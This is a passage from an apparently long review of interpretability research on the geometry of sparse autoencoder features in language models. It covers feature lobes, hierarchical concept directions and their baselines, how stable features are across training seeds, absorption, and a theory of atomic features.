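Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to remove such distractions. It keeps the directions in which pairs with different relations differ a lot and pairs with the same relation differ little. This made the groups much tighter and the parallelograms much more accurate.

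Some of this improvement comes from the method, which is given the correct relations and searches for a projection in which pairs with the same relation lie close together. If there are fewer word pairs than dimensions, it can usually find such a projection even for pairs sorted at random. A good control would be to shuffle the pairs among the relations, repeat the analysis, and test both versions on pairs left out of the fitting. Li and colleagues report no such control for the parallelograms. They also showed the improvement in activations rather than SAE features, so it is weak evidence about the concept map they set out to study.

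### Middle scale: features that fire together

At the middle scale, the hypothesis is that features that tend to fire together also have similar directions. Li and colleagues call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 41 active per token. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text, through the model and recorded which features fired in each block of 256 tokens, using at most four blocks per document.

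Next, they needed a number for how closely two features are associated. They tried five formulas, and the one that matched the geometry best was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (n₁₁·n₀₀ − n₁₀·n₀₁) / √(a·(N − a)·b·(N − b))

N is the number of blocks. Feature A fires in a blocks and feature B fires in b blocks. Both fire in n₁₁ blocks, neither in n₀₀, only A in n₁₀, and only B in n₀₁.

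Suppose that out of 1,000 blocks, A fires in 100, B in 80, and both in 40. Then A fires without B in 60 blocks, B without A in 40, and neither fires in 860:

φ = (40 × 860 − 60 × 40) / √(100 × 900 × 80 × 920) = 32,000 / 81,388 ≈ 0.39

If A and B were unrelated, they would share about eight blocks, and φ would be the only one of the five formulas to give zero.

| Measure | 40 shared blocks | 8 shared blocks (chance) |
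|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.39 | 0 |
| Jaccard (shared blocks ÷ blocks with either feature) | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Dice (twice the shared blocks ÷ a + b) | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Overlap (shared blocks ÷ blocks with the rarer feature) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Simple matching (blocks with both or neither ÷ all blocks) | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Phi is poor at identifying which narrow concepts belong under which broad ones, because it can reach 1 only if the two features are equally common. Suppose that a feature for animals fires in 500 of the 1,000 blocks, and a feature for otters fires in ten of those 500 and nowhere else. The otter feature never fires without the animal feature, but phi is only 0.10.

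Li and colleagues sorted the features into groups using only which features fired together. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

They compared these groups with the geometry in two ways. First, they grouped the features again using only the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level they found after shuffling the labels of the geometric groups. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction and tested it on the 20% of features they had held back. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions. Both tests use the full directions,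 so the distortions of flat maps don't affect them.

### Large scale: the shape of the whole cloud

If each feature's direction is a point, the dictionary is a cloud of points. The null hypothesis at this scale is that the cloud is round, with the same spread in every direction. To test this, Li and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the cloud along one of its perpendicular axes, starting with the longest. In a round cloud, they would be nearly equal. Instead, they fell roughly as a power law:

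variance along axis k ≈ C·k^α

The hundredth axis had about 11% as much variance as the first at layer 12 (α = −0.47), and about a third as much at layers 0 and 24 (α ≈ −0.25). Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions.

They also found that the variance of the model's own activations fell much more slowly than that of the SAE features, so part of the shape may come from the SAE and not from Gemma. The paper also measures how tightly the points cluster, but this result is hard to use because its description is inconsistent. It describes the middle layers as strongly clustered but also as having reduced "clustering entropy", which it defines so that higher values mean more clustering.

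### What rejecting a random baseline establishes

The figure of 954 standard deviations rules out luck as the reason the lobes match the geometry, but it doesn't mean the match is close. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is barely biased, but after a million tosses the result is 20 standard deviations from what a fair coin would give. A large dictionary also makes small effects detectable.

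Rejecting a baseline also doesn't show which alternative is right. Both baselines in the lobe test remove every connection between a feature's direction and its firing, so the test would reject them if there were any connection, whatever its cause.

The SAE itself may cause this connection. If two features have similar reading directions in the encoder, the same activations will tend to trigger both, so direction and joint firing aren't fully independent measurements. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the connection was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12, and a purely mechanical effect should be present at both.

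The text is another possible source of this structure. The Pile mixes programs, scientific papers, chat logs and parliamentary debates, and each kind of document has its own vocabulary. Any system that gives similar vectors to words that appear together would have a "code lobe", even if it couldn't write code. Heap and colleagues found that even Pythia networks with random weights preserve a lot of the structure of their input.

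Repeating the analysis on two stricter baselines would help to separate these causes. One is an SAE trained on a randomised copy of Gemma, and the other is simple word embeddings made from the same documents. If the lobes appeared there too, they would still be real, but they would not be evidence of anything special about how Gemma works. Li and colleagues used neither baseline and studied only one model. They say they have not explained why the structure forms. Interventions would be needed to test whether the lobes do different jobs, as the comparison with brains suggests.

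### Hierarchies as perpendicular directions

A more specific hypothesis about shape concerns hierarchies, such as dog, mammal and animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive it from a requirement about steering. Adding the "animal" direction to an activation should make the next word more likely to be an animal without changing the relative odds of a mammal and a bird. If it changed those odds, the direction would mix "animal" with a narrower concept.

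At the model's last step, the score for each token is the product of the activation with a fixed vector for that token, called its unembedding. The requirement therefore implies that all animal words have the same product with the animal direction, so that "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". Park and colleagues use this to give each direction a length as well. They then prove that the vector for a broad concept is perpendicular to the difference between a narrower concept and the broad one:

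animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

For example, animal could be (2, 0), mammal (2, 1) and bird (2, −1). Going from animal to mammal adds (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). Mammal and bird share the animal part, so their cosine similarity is 0.6 even though they are alternatives. The theory also predicts that a set of alternatives forms a polytope, a shape with one corner for each alternative. Mammal, bird and fish, for instance, would form a triangle.

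Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates, and the model's behaviour doesn't determine which coordinates to use. Park and colleagues choose them by whitening, which stretches and squeezes the space so that the unembeddings of the whole vocabulary have the same spread in every direction. Without whitening, the predicted right angles don't appear.

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tested its theory on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words into broader and narrower categories. In Gemma 2B, it estimated a vector for each concept from 70% of the concept's words. The inner product of this vector with the vectors of the remaining words was about the predicted value, while for random words it was near zero. Subtracting the vector of a broader concept, such as "animal", from that of a narrower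 one, such as "dog", gave a vector close to perpendicular to the broader concept's. The results were similar in Llama 3 8B.

They also calculated how adding a vector would change the model's scores. The table gives the average change in the score difference between pairs of words, with the standard deviation across pairs.

| Direction added | Change in that contrast | Change in a narrower contrast |
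|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal to reptile: −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal to food: 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete to player: −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The narrower contrasts hardly change on average, as the theory requires, though individual pairs of words often shift by a point or more. The change in score is the product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings, so it is the same whatever text the model is reading, and this isn't a separate test of the model's behaviour. Park and colleagues also estimated these vectors from all the available words, including the ones in the test.

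### The same geometry for nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories of about 100 random words each, one of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The categories formed the same kind of polytope as real ones, and their plots showed the same right angles. Plots of random, untrained unembeddings showed the right angles too. They also expected words for joy to have negative values on the axis for sadness, since the two are opposites, but in another plot these words were spread around zero.

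They give two reasons. First, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others, so each category becomes a corner and polytopes are nearly unavoidable. Second, the right angles come from whitening, which pushes the word vectors towards being perpendicular to one another. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, whitening makes them exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy passes the test.

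To see this, take six words with perpendicular vectors of length one, declare the first three to be a category, and make the first word a subcategory. If the vector for a category is the average of its words, then:

- parent = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)
- child = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- child − parent = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

The inner product of the parent with the difference is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, whatever the words mean. Gemma 2B has far more tokens than dimensions (2,048), so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the argument still holds approximately.

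Park, the first author of the original paper, replied that the first version had indeed lacked baselines and that a revised one included them. In one new baseline, the parent is a random concept. If high dimensions alone explained the result, this baseline should give right angles too, but the cosine similarity was far from zero. This is because subtracting the parent from an unrelated, perpendicular child gives a vector that is not perpendicular to the parent. For example, if the parent is (1, 0) and the child is (0, 1), the child minus the parent is (−1, 1), and its cosine similarity with the parent is −0.71.

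The second baseline supported the objection. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings among the words, so that "mammal" became a meaningless collection inside a larger one, and the right angles remained. As in the example with six words, right angles appear whenever the child's words are among the parent's, so the plots in the first version were no evidence about meaning.

To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that some of the words used for "mammal" were missing from those used for "animal". If word vectors are perpendicular and the parent has twice as many words as the child, this sampling should move the cosine similarity from zero to about −0.24. The similarity fell to around −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed close to zero with the real ones.

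Park also recalculated the emotion example from Golechha and colleagues' word lists, because their plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. The cosine similarity was 0.22 between joy and sadness, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference between the two vectors, so the predicted right angle was absent. A small positive similarity seems reasonable for two emotions, since people often write about them in similar sentences.

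The objection holds for the polytopes. Park answers that the theory also predicts that words will gather at the corners, but in practice they are somewhat dispersed. The right angles still appear in the better test, but this shows only that mammal words resemble other mammal and animal words closely enough for the averages to line up when the samples don't fully overlap. It doesn't show that Gemma has a special way of representing hierarchies.

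### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar geometry from a simple fact about text, which is that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other more often. For words i and j, they measure this with

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i·P_j)

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur close together and P_i·P_j is what it would be if they were unrelated. M is zero for unrelated words and never more than 2. In English Wikipedia, its average falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet.

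Word2vec, an early method for making word embeddings, gives words vectors whose products approximate M. The geometry then follows from the table of M. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it looks like this:

| | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fish | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Flower | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

If we give the animals the value +1 and the plants −1, and multiply the table by this pattern, each animal gets 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2 and each plant gets −1.2. This is the original pattern multiplied by 1.2, so the pattern is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.2. The same calculation with +1 for bird, −1 for fish and zero for the plants gives an eigenvalue of 0.6. The word vectors are therefore spread more widely between plants and animals than between birds and fish.

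Nava and Wyart prove that this holds in general for regular trees. As long as co-occurrence falls with distance, the main axes separate the broad branches first and then the finer ones. The derivation doesn't cover steering or any use a model might make of the hierarchy.

They tested the prediction on thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. For each tree, they compared the main axes predicted by the theory with those of the word vectors. The match was well above chance for word2vec, as expected, and also for Gemma 2B's unembeddings. It also beat a strict baseline that keeps the same 15 vectors and shuffles only their positions in the tree. The result was similar with and without whitening, so Golechha and colleagues' explanation of the right angles doesn't apply here.

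Nava and Wyart then repeated Park and colleagues' test, with the separate 70% samples, on artificial vectors built only from the fitted fall in co-occurrence. Again, the differences between children and parents were nearly perpendicular to the parents, and random parents gave a very different result. This is probably because words on the same branch have similar vectors, so a child's average still overlaps with its parent's when the samples share few words.

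The hierarchy in the unembeddings is real, and this theory explains it and predicts details of its shape that Park and colleagues' account doesn't. But the same right angles appear in vectors made from word counts, so finding them in a language model is not evidence that the model has a mechanism for reasoning about categories.

Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that this organisation does not arise because it is useful, but their results don't quite establish this. The theory covers word2vec, not the training of transformers, and they ran no interventions to test whether or how Gemma uses the geometry. They also tested activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, where the match was much weaker, though still above the baselines. Most of the geometry in these layers, where SAEs are usually trained, therefore remains unexplained.

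Co-occurrence may account for some of Li and colleagues' findings too. Nava and Wyart cite earlier theoretical work showing that parallelograms like the one with king and queen arise when attributes such as gender influence which words appear together. Co-occurrence is an even more obvious candidate explanation for the lobes, because Li and colleagues defined them by which features fire in the same stretch of text.

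### Trees and other shapes

All of these tests of hierarchy assume that concepts form a tree. WordNet isn't quite a tree, because some concepts have several parents, and both research teams kept only one parent for each of these. A good match with the resulting tree doesn't show that a tree is the best description.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that Park and colleagues define a concept only by its members and ignore the attributes that the members share. In Xiong's alternative, each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region of space where all of its attributes are above their thresholds. Adding attributes narrows the concept, and a concept can fall under several broader ones. The concepts form a lattice, in which any two concepts have a most general concept that falls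 under both and a most specific one that covers both.

Any table of objects and attributes, even a random one, produces a lattice, so finding one is not a discovery about language models. The testable claim is that directions in the model recover the right attributes and put the concepts in the right order. Xiong tests this on five areas of WordNet, such as animals and food, with attributes that GPT-4o assigned to each concept.

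### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Unembeddings describe single tokens at the model's last step, so they can't show how a model handles multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth" or what happens in earlier layers. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four Llama and Qwen models. They gave a model text such as "Tokyo is part of" and fitted a linear rule that predicts the activation for "Japan" in a later layer from the activation for "Tokyo" in an earlier one. Running the rule backwards gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the earlier layer.

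Sakata and colleagues fitted these rules on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. Average accuracy at identifying the correct parent was between 0.74 and 0.84, depending on the model. When they shuffled the parents within the same level of the hierarchy, accuracy fell below 0.02. This baseline is demanding because a rule that only distinguished cities from countries would do equally well with or without the shuffling.

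They also tested whether the models use the directions. For example, with the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now preferred Germany. On average, such edits worked 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size. Co-occurrence geometry alone can't provide this evidence that the model uses the directions. However, the edits changed every layer at once, so they don't show where the model uses the information.

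Some hierarchies were easy to read from the activations but hard to edit. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified an organism's parent in the hierarchy 80% of the time, but editing them changed the model's answer only 12% of the time. For research topics, fewer than one in five edits succeeded in every model. A map could therefore show a hierarchy that has little effect on the model's answers, or that affects them through directions the method didn't find.

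Even successful edits don't prove that the model uses a hierarchy, because it might have stored "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Europe" as separate facts. To test this, Sakata and colleagues edited only the immediate parent and looked at the model's predictions about higher levels. If a model works out the continent from the country, then moving Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia, whereas moving it to Germany should leave it in Europe. Some edits had these effects, but the success rate varied with the model and the subject, so the evidence that models use a hierarchy is partial.

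## Testing whether a model has one fixed set of basic features

Li and colleagues found their lobes in a single dictionary of Gemma 2 2B. If a second SAE divided the same activations into different features, the lobes and any other structure in the map might look different too. It therefore matters whether a language model has one fixed set of basic features that every good method would find, or whether the mapping method partly creates them.

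If a model has one fixed set of basic features, SAEs trained from different random starting points should find the same features. A larger dictionary should keep the features of a smaller one and add new ones, and a feature for a general concept should be active whenever that concept is present. SAEs often fail all of these tests.

### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

An SAE starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M. Both training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the seed.

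Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to work out which feature in one dictionary corresponds to which in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose that one SAE has features A, B and C, the other has X, Y and Z, and their similarities are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
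| B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If we matched every feature to its nearest neighbour, A and B would both be matched to X. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A with Y, B with X, and C with Z, though it pairs C with Z only because no better match was left.

Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features in the two Pythia dictionaries were shared. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

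Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Labels for features without a match scored lower on average, but some scored very well, which suggests that these features are not all noise. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that Pythia has no feature for those citations.

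Agreement between two dictionaries depends on the design of the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with smaller dictionaries, longer training and fewer active features. SAEs of the original design, with ReLU and a penalty on feature strength, agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small dictionaries of this kind for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared. The instability therefore comes partly from the use of newer and larger SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

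According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. SAEs that start with the same random directions may end up with similar features partly for that reason. Researchers who find matching features in neighbouring layers of Gemma Scope should therefore repeat the comparison with SAEs trained from different seeds.

### More data and shared subspaces

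One possible explanation is that the SAEs had too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE of Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction settled much sooner than the features and was already close to the reference SAE's after 5 million tokens.

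More data helps, but it may not be enough. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually find the same features as one trained on all of it, provided that training succeeds and there is only one best set of features. The second condition is disputed. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as were used for the largest SAEs in this comparison, and most of their features still depended on the seed.

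*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that different SAEs may cover the same region of the activation space with different axes. Suppose some of a model's activity lies in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either SAE can rebuild any point in the plane exactly by adding positive amounts of at most two of its directions. But no direction in the first set has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the second, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would count all six as unmatched.

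The paper tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds almost always found the other 80. A feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, although the SAEs found similar regions for these features.

According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of this work, the unstable features in real SAEs also cluster in such regions and contribute little to reconstructing activations or predicting text. This is more reassuring for someone studying a model's typical behaviour than for someone looking for a rare concept, because a rare concept also contributes little to an average over ordinary text.

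Claims about structure may hold even if individual features differ between SAEs. For example, two SAEs could both have a lobe for computer code even if few of the features in it match. Testing this would require repeating Li and colleagues' analysis on several SAEs trained with different seeds.

### Feature splitting and absorption

A dictionary's entries also change with its size. As the dictionary grows, several narrow features replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. One of the smaller Claude dictionaries has a general San Francisco feature, and the corresponding part of the largest one has features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio. The narrow features may not be basic either. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which a second SAE, called a meta SAE, broke an SAE's features down into more specific parts.

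Absorption, which leaves a general feature such as "maths" inactive when a specific one such as "algebra" is active, can also change the specific feature's direction. Suppose an SAE's dictionary has one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion", with decoder directions p and q. The activation for "lion" contains both directions, so reconstructing p + q takes two features. If the SAE changes the lion feature's direction to p + q, it needs only that feature. The model still represents the first letter of "lion", but the map no longer shows this because the L feature is inactive.

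Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured this effect in gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns a whole text into a single list of 3,072 numbers. They gave it common English words one at a time. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the best feature for words starting with "a" was active on all the test words that started with "ah", but on only 24% of those that started with "ab". A separate feature was active on 87% of the "ab" words. Its direction was roughly 0.85 times the direction for "ab" plus 0.36 times the direction for "a", as the lion example would lead us to expect. (They took the two directions from a much larger dictionary.)

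Absorption probably doesn't explain why seeds matter so much. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their MLP dictionaries, but they warn that their test has mostly been used on the residual stream and may miss absorption in MLPs.

### A theory with fixed features

Peng and colleagues argue that a model could have a fixed set of features even though SAEs behave in these ways. They start by assuming a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is exactly the weighted sum of concept directions.

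The directions, a₁ to a_M, are the model's atoms, and their strengths are never negative. There can be far more atoms than dimensions, but at most K of them are active on any text. The theory also requires the atoms to be distinct enough that different sets of K atoms never produce the same activation. Formally, there must be a constant γ above zero such that

‖v₁·a₁ + … + v_M·a_M‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of numbers v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) fails this test for K = 2, because it can produce (1.4, 0.2) in two ways.

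From this assumption, Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem. It requires texts varied enough that every combination of K atoms occurs and the atoms' strengths vary freely. Suppose a second dictionary also rebuilds every activation exactly and meets the same kind of distinctness condition. It can't use fewer than K active features. If it has fewer than M entries, it must use at least 2K active features on some texts. If it has M entries and uses K active features, it is the same dictionary in a different order. For example, if a model had a million atoms and used up to 50 at a time, a second dictionary with 999,999 entries would sometimes need at least 100 active features.

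Peng and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, so the doubts are about whether the theorem applies to real models. Real SAEs never rebuild activations exactly. The theorem also allows other dictionaries that are at least as large as the true one and use more features per text, and nobody knows the true dictionary's size (M) or its number of features per text (K) for a real model. They acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against their starting assumption.

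Their second result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold all the atoms. They explain it with a vocabulary game in which you see a tree beside a sidewalk every day and have to describe your days in few words. You could invent the word "sidewalktree", which would save a word each time. But to describe a tree on its own, you would then have to invent a second word and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". As long as trees and sidewalks sometimes appear separately, you have a reason to adopt the ordinary words.

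This is a partial answer to the worry that an SAE will learn "A and B" as a single feature when two concepts often occur together. Peng and colleagues accept that a very small dictionary might do this, but they prove that a well-trained dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of texts on which the atom is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms less common than the m-th. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms qualify, starting with the most common.

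The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, T(m) is proportional to 1/m, and the condition covers roughly the √(m/C) most common atoms. Even with C as low as 1, a dictionary of 131,072 features is guaranteed to contain only about 360 of them. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the proof guarantees. The proof also assumes that the SAE allows exactly K active features, though the simulations suggest that the number can differ somewhat from K.

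The theory guarantees less when features form a hierarchy, such as when a feature for dogs is never active without one for animals. If the animal direction is (1, 0), the dog direction is (0.6, 0.8), and both have strength 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). An animal strength of 1.6 and a dog direction of (0, 0.8), with the dog strength still 1, give the same activation. Each feature is active on the same texts in both versions, but the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.6 in the first and zero in the second. An SAE can therefore recover when the features are active without determining their directions. In a test of hierarchical geometry, a right angle between two SAE features could come from which of several equally good descriptions the SAE happened to learn.

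### Testing the theory's predictions

The theory makes three predictions:

- Many features in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share many features.
- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and the specific ones that belong under them.

Peng and colleagues tested these on gemini-embedding-2 and on llama-embed-nemotron-8b, an open embedding model. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of about 90 million texts, using nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. They counted two features as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so the directions could be up to about 45 degrees apart. This is less strict than Paulo and Belrose's test, which also compared the encoders.

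| Dictionary size | Matched with a different seed (Gemini) | Matched in every larger dictionary (Gemini) | Matched in every larger dictionary (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 51% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 69% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% | 39% |

For dictionaries of 4,096 features, about 70% of the features had a match in all five larger dictionaries, so growing a dictionary doesn't simply replace broad features with narrow ones. Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. The table also confirms that the seed affects which features are learned, especially in large dictionaries. Both results can hold because the number of matched features can rise while their share falls. In the Gemini dictionaries, 2,974 of 4,096 features had matches at every larger size, compared with 15,881 of 32,768. These results suggest that as dictionaries grow, the number of stable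 features rises, but the number that depend on the training run rises even faster.

To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched, depending on the pair of dictionaries. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which the embeddings vary most. At most 15% of those axes matched, and usually almost none did.

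This baseline shows that similar data doesn't automatically produce matches, but it is easy to beat because principal components have to be perpendicular and can change a lot when the mix of texts changes. Most large collections of text also cover common subjects such as food and music, so SAEs might find features for them even if the model weren't built from atoms. Repeating the test on an embedding model with random weights would help to separate these explanations. The prediction that "many" features will match also doesn't specify how few matches would count as failure.

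To test the third prediction, Peng and colleagues looked for features that picked out first letters, countries and continents, and groups of organisms. On average, the two largest dictionary sizes recovered these features best at every level of the hierarchies. Some general features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and came back in large ones. The table shows how often the best Gemini feature for words starting with "a" was active on four groups of such words.

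| Dictionary size | Active features allowed per text | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip with a family of three atoms: pet, cat and dog. If a dictionary has only one entry for this family, the best entry is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and it is active on both cats and dogs. With two entries, the best choices are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no single entry is active on all pets. They call these blends molecules. With three entries, each atom can have its own.

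However, the largest dictionary was also allowed four times as many active features per text. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same allowance, the dip disappeared. The general feature therefore seems to get lost mainly because the SAE is allowed too few active features, so its return in the largest dictionary isn't good evidence that size alone has an effect. This suggests an easy remedy for absorption, but with 128 active features instead of 32, the share of features in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary that matched in every larger one fell from 73% to 59%.

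The theory also gives a reason to doubt the neighbourhoods in existing maps. The features for the bridge and Alcatraz may have similar directions because both are molecules containing a San Francisco atom. In a dictionary with enough entries and enough active features, that atom would become a separate feature and much of the similarity would disappear. Among Gemini features for words starting with "a", the median similarity fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 entries to 0.008 in one of 131,072. This is only one small family of features, and the larger dictionary again allowed more active features. But if the pattern is general, the closeness that Anthropic took as a sign of how Claude organises concepts partly reflects the SAE's settings.

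All of these tests used embedding models, which are trained for tasks such as search, rather than chat models. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream a natural next step. Until someone repeats the tests there, Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure for Llama is more relevant to maps of chat models, although it comes from an MLP.

### Concepts that form circles and curves

In the atomic theory, each basic feature has one direction, but some concepts may need more than one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Seven days spread evenly around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so moving two days ahead from any day means turning by about 103 degrees. An SAE might represent this circle as seven separate features, one for each day. The map would then have no entry for the cycle, although someone could work it out by comparing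 the seven directions.

Quantities that vary smoothly are harder to divide into basic features. Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width, which requires counting the characters in the line. The count lay along a curve in the activations, and each feature covered one stretch of it. The researchers could explain the computation more simply by describing the curve, and called the burden of working with so many fragments a "complexity tax". But they used the features to find the curve, and had no general method for finding other curves.

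A smooth curve has no natural boundaries between features. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs with different seeds may divide such curves differently, which would explain some of the instability. SAEs can also match closely without having found basic features. If two SAEs each place 12 features evenly around a circle, every feature in one is within 15 degrees of a feature in the other. They would all match with a cosine similarity of at least about 0.97, even though none of the 24 directions is special.

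A stricter test can detect this, because each feature on such a circle would usually have several partners above 0.7. Peng and colleagues repeated their comparison of different texts, counting a pair only if neither feature had another partner above that threshold. The share of matches fell only slightly, from 26–59% to 25–57%, so densely covered curves can't account for most of them.

Peng and colleagues also argue that curves are compatible with basic features. They gave gemini-embedding-2 all 366 dates of the year, recorded the strengths of 12 month-related features, and found that they could recover the curved arrangement from these strengths alone. For example, a date in late January might activate the January feature strongly and the February feature weakly, and gradual shifts like this can produce a smooth path through the year. But they chose the features by exploring the data, and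 the model might still compute with the curve itself, even if the curve can be rebuilt from 12 features.

How much these structures matter for SAE maps depends largely on whether they are still linear in the broader sense that features add together. In July 2024, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, argued that this matters much more than whether each feature is one-dimensional. They expected most methods to need little change for features with several dimensions, but thought it would be "back to the drawing board" if features didn't add together. On this view, circles are a reason to group some of a map's entries into larger units, but not to abandon the map.

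### Neurons as the basic units

A third possibility is that the model already has suitable units, its MLP neurons. These are different from the numbers in the residual stream. An MLP's output is a sum:

MLP(h) = n₁(h)·w₁ + n₂(h)·w₂ + …

Each MLP neuron computes a strength nᵢ(h) and adds that amount of a fixed vector wᵢ to the residual stream. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but the dictionary is part of the model, so it doesn't depend on a second network or its seed. The argument that residual-stream coordinates can be freely mixed doesn't apply to neurons, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

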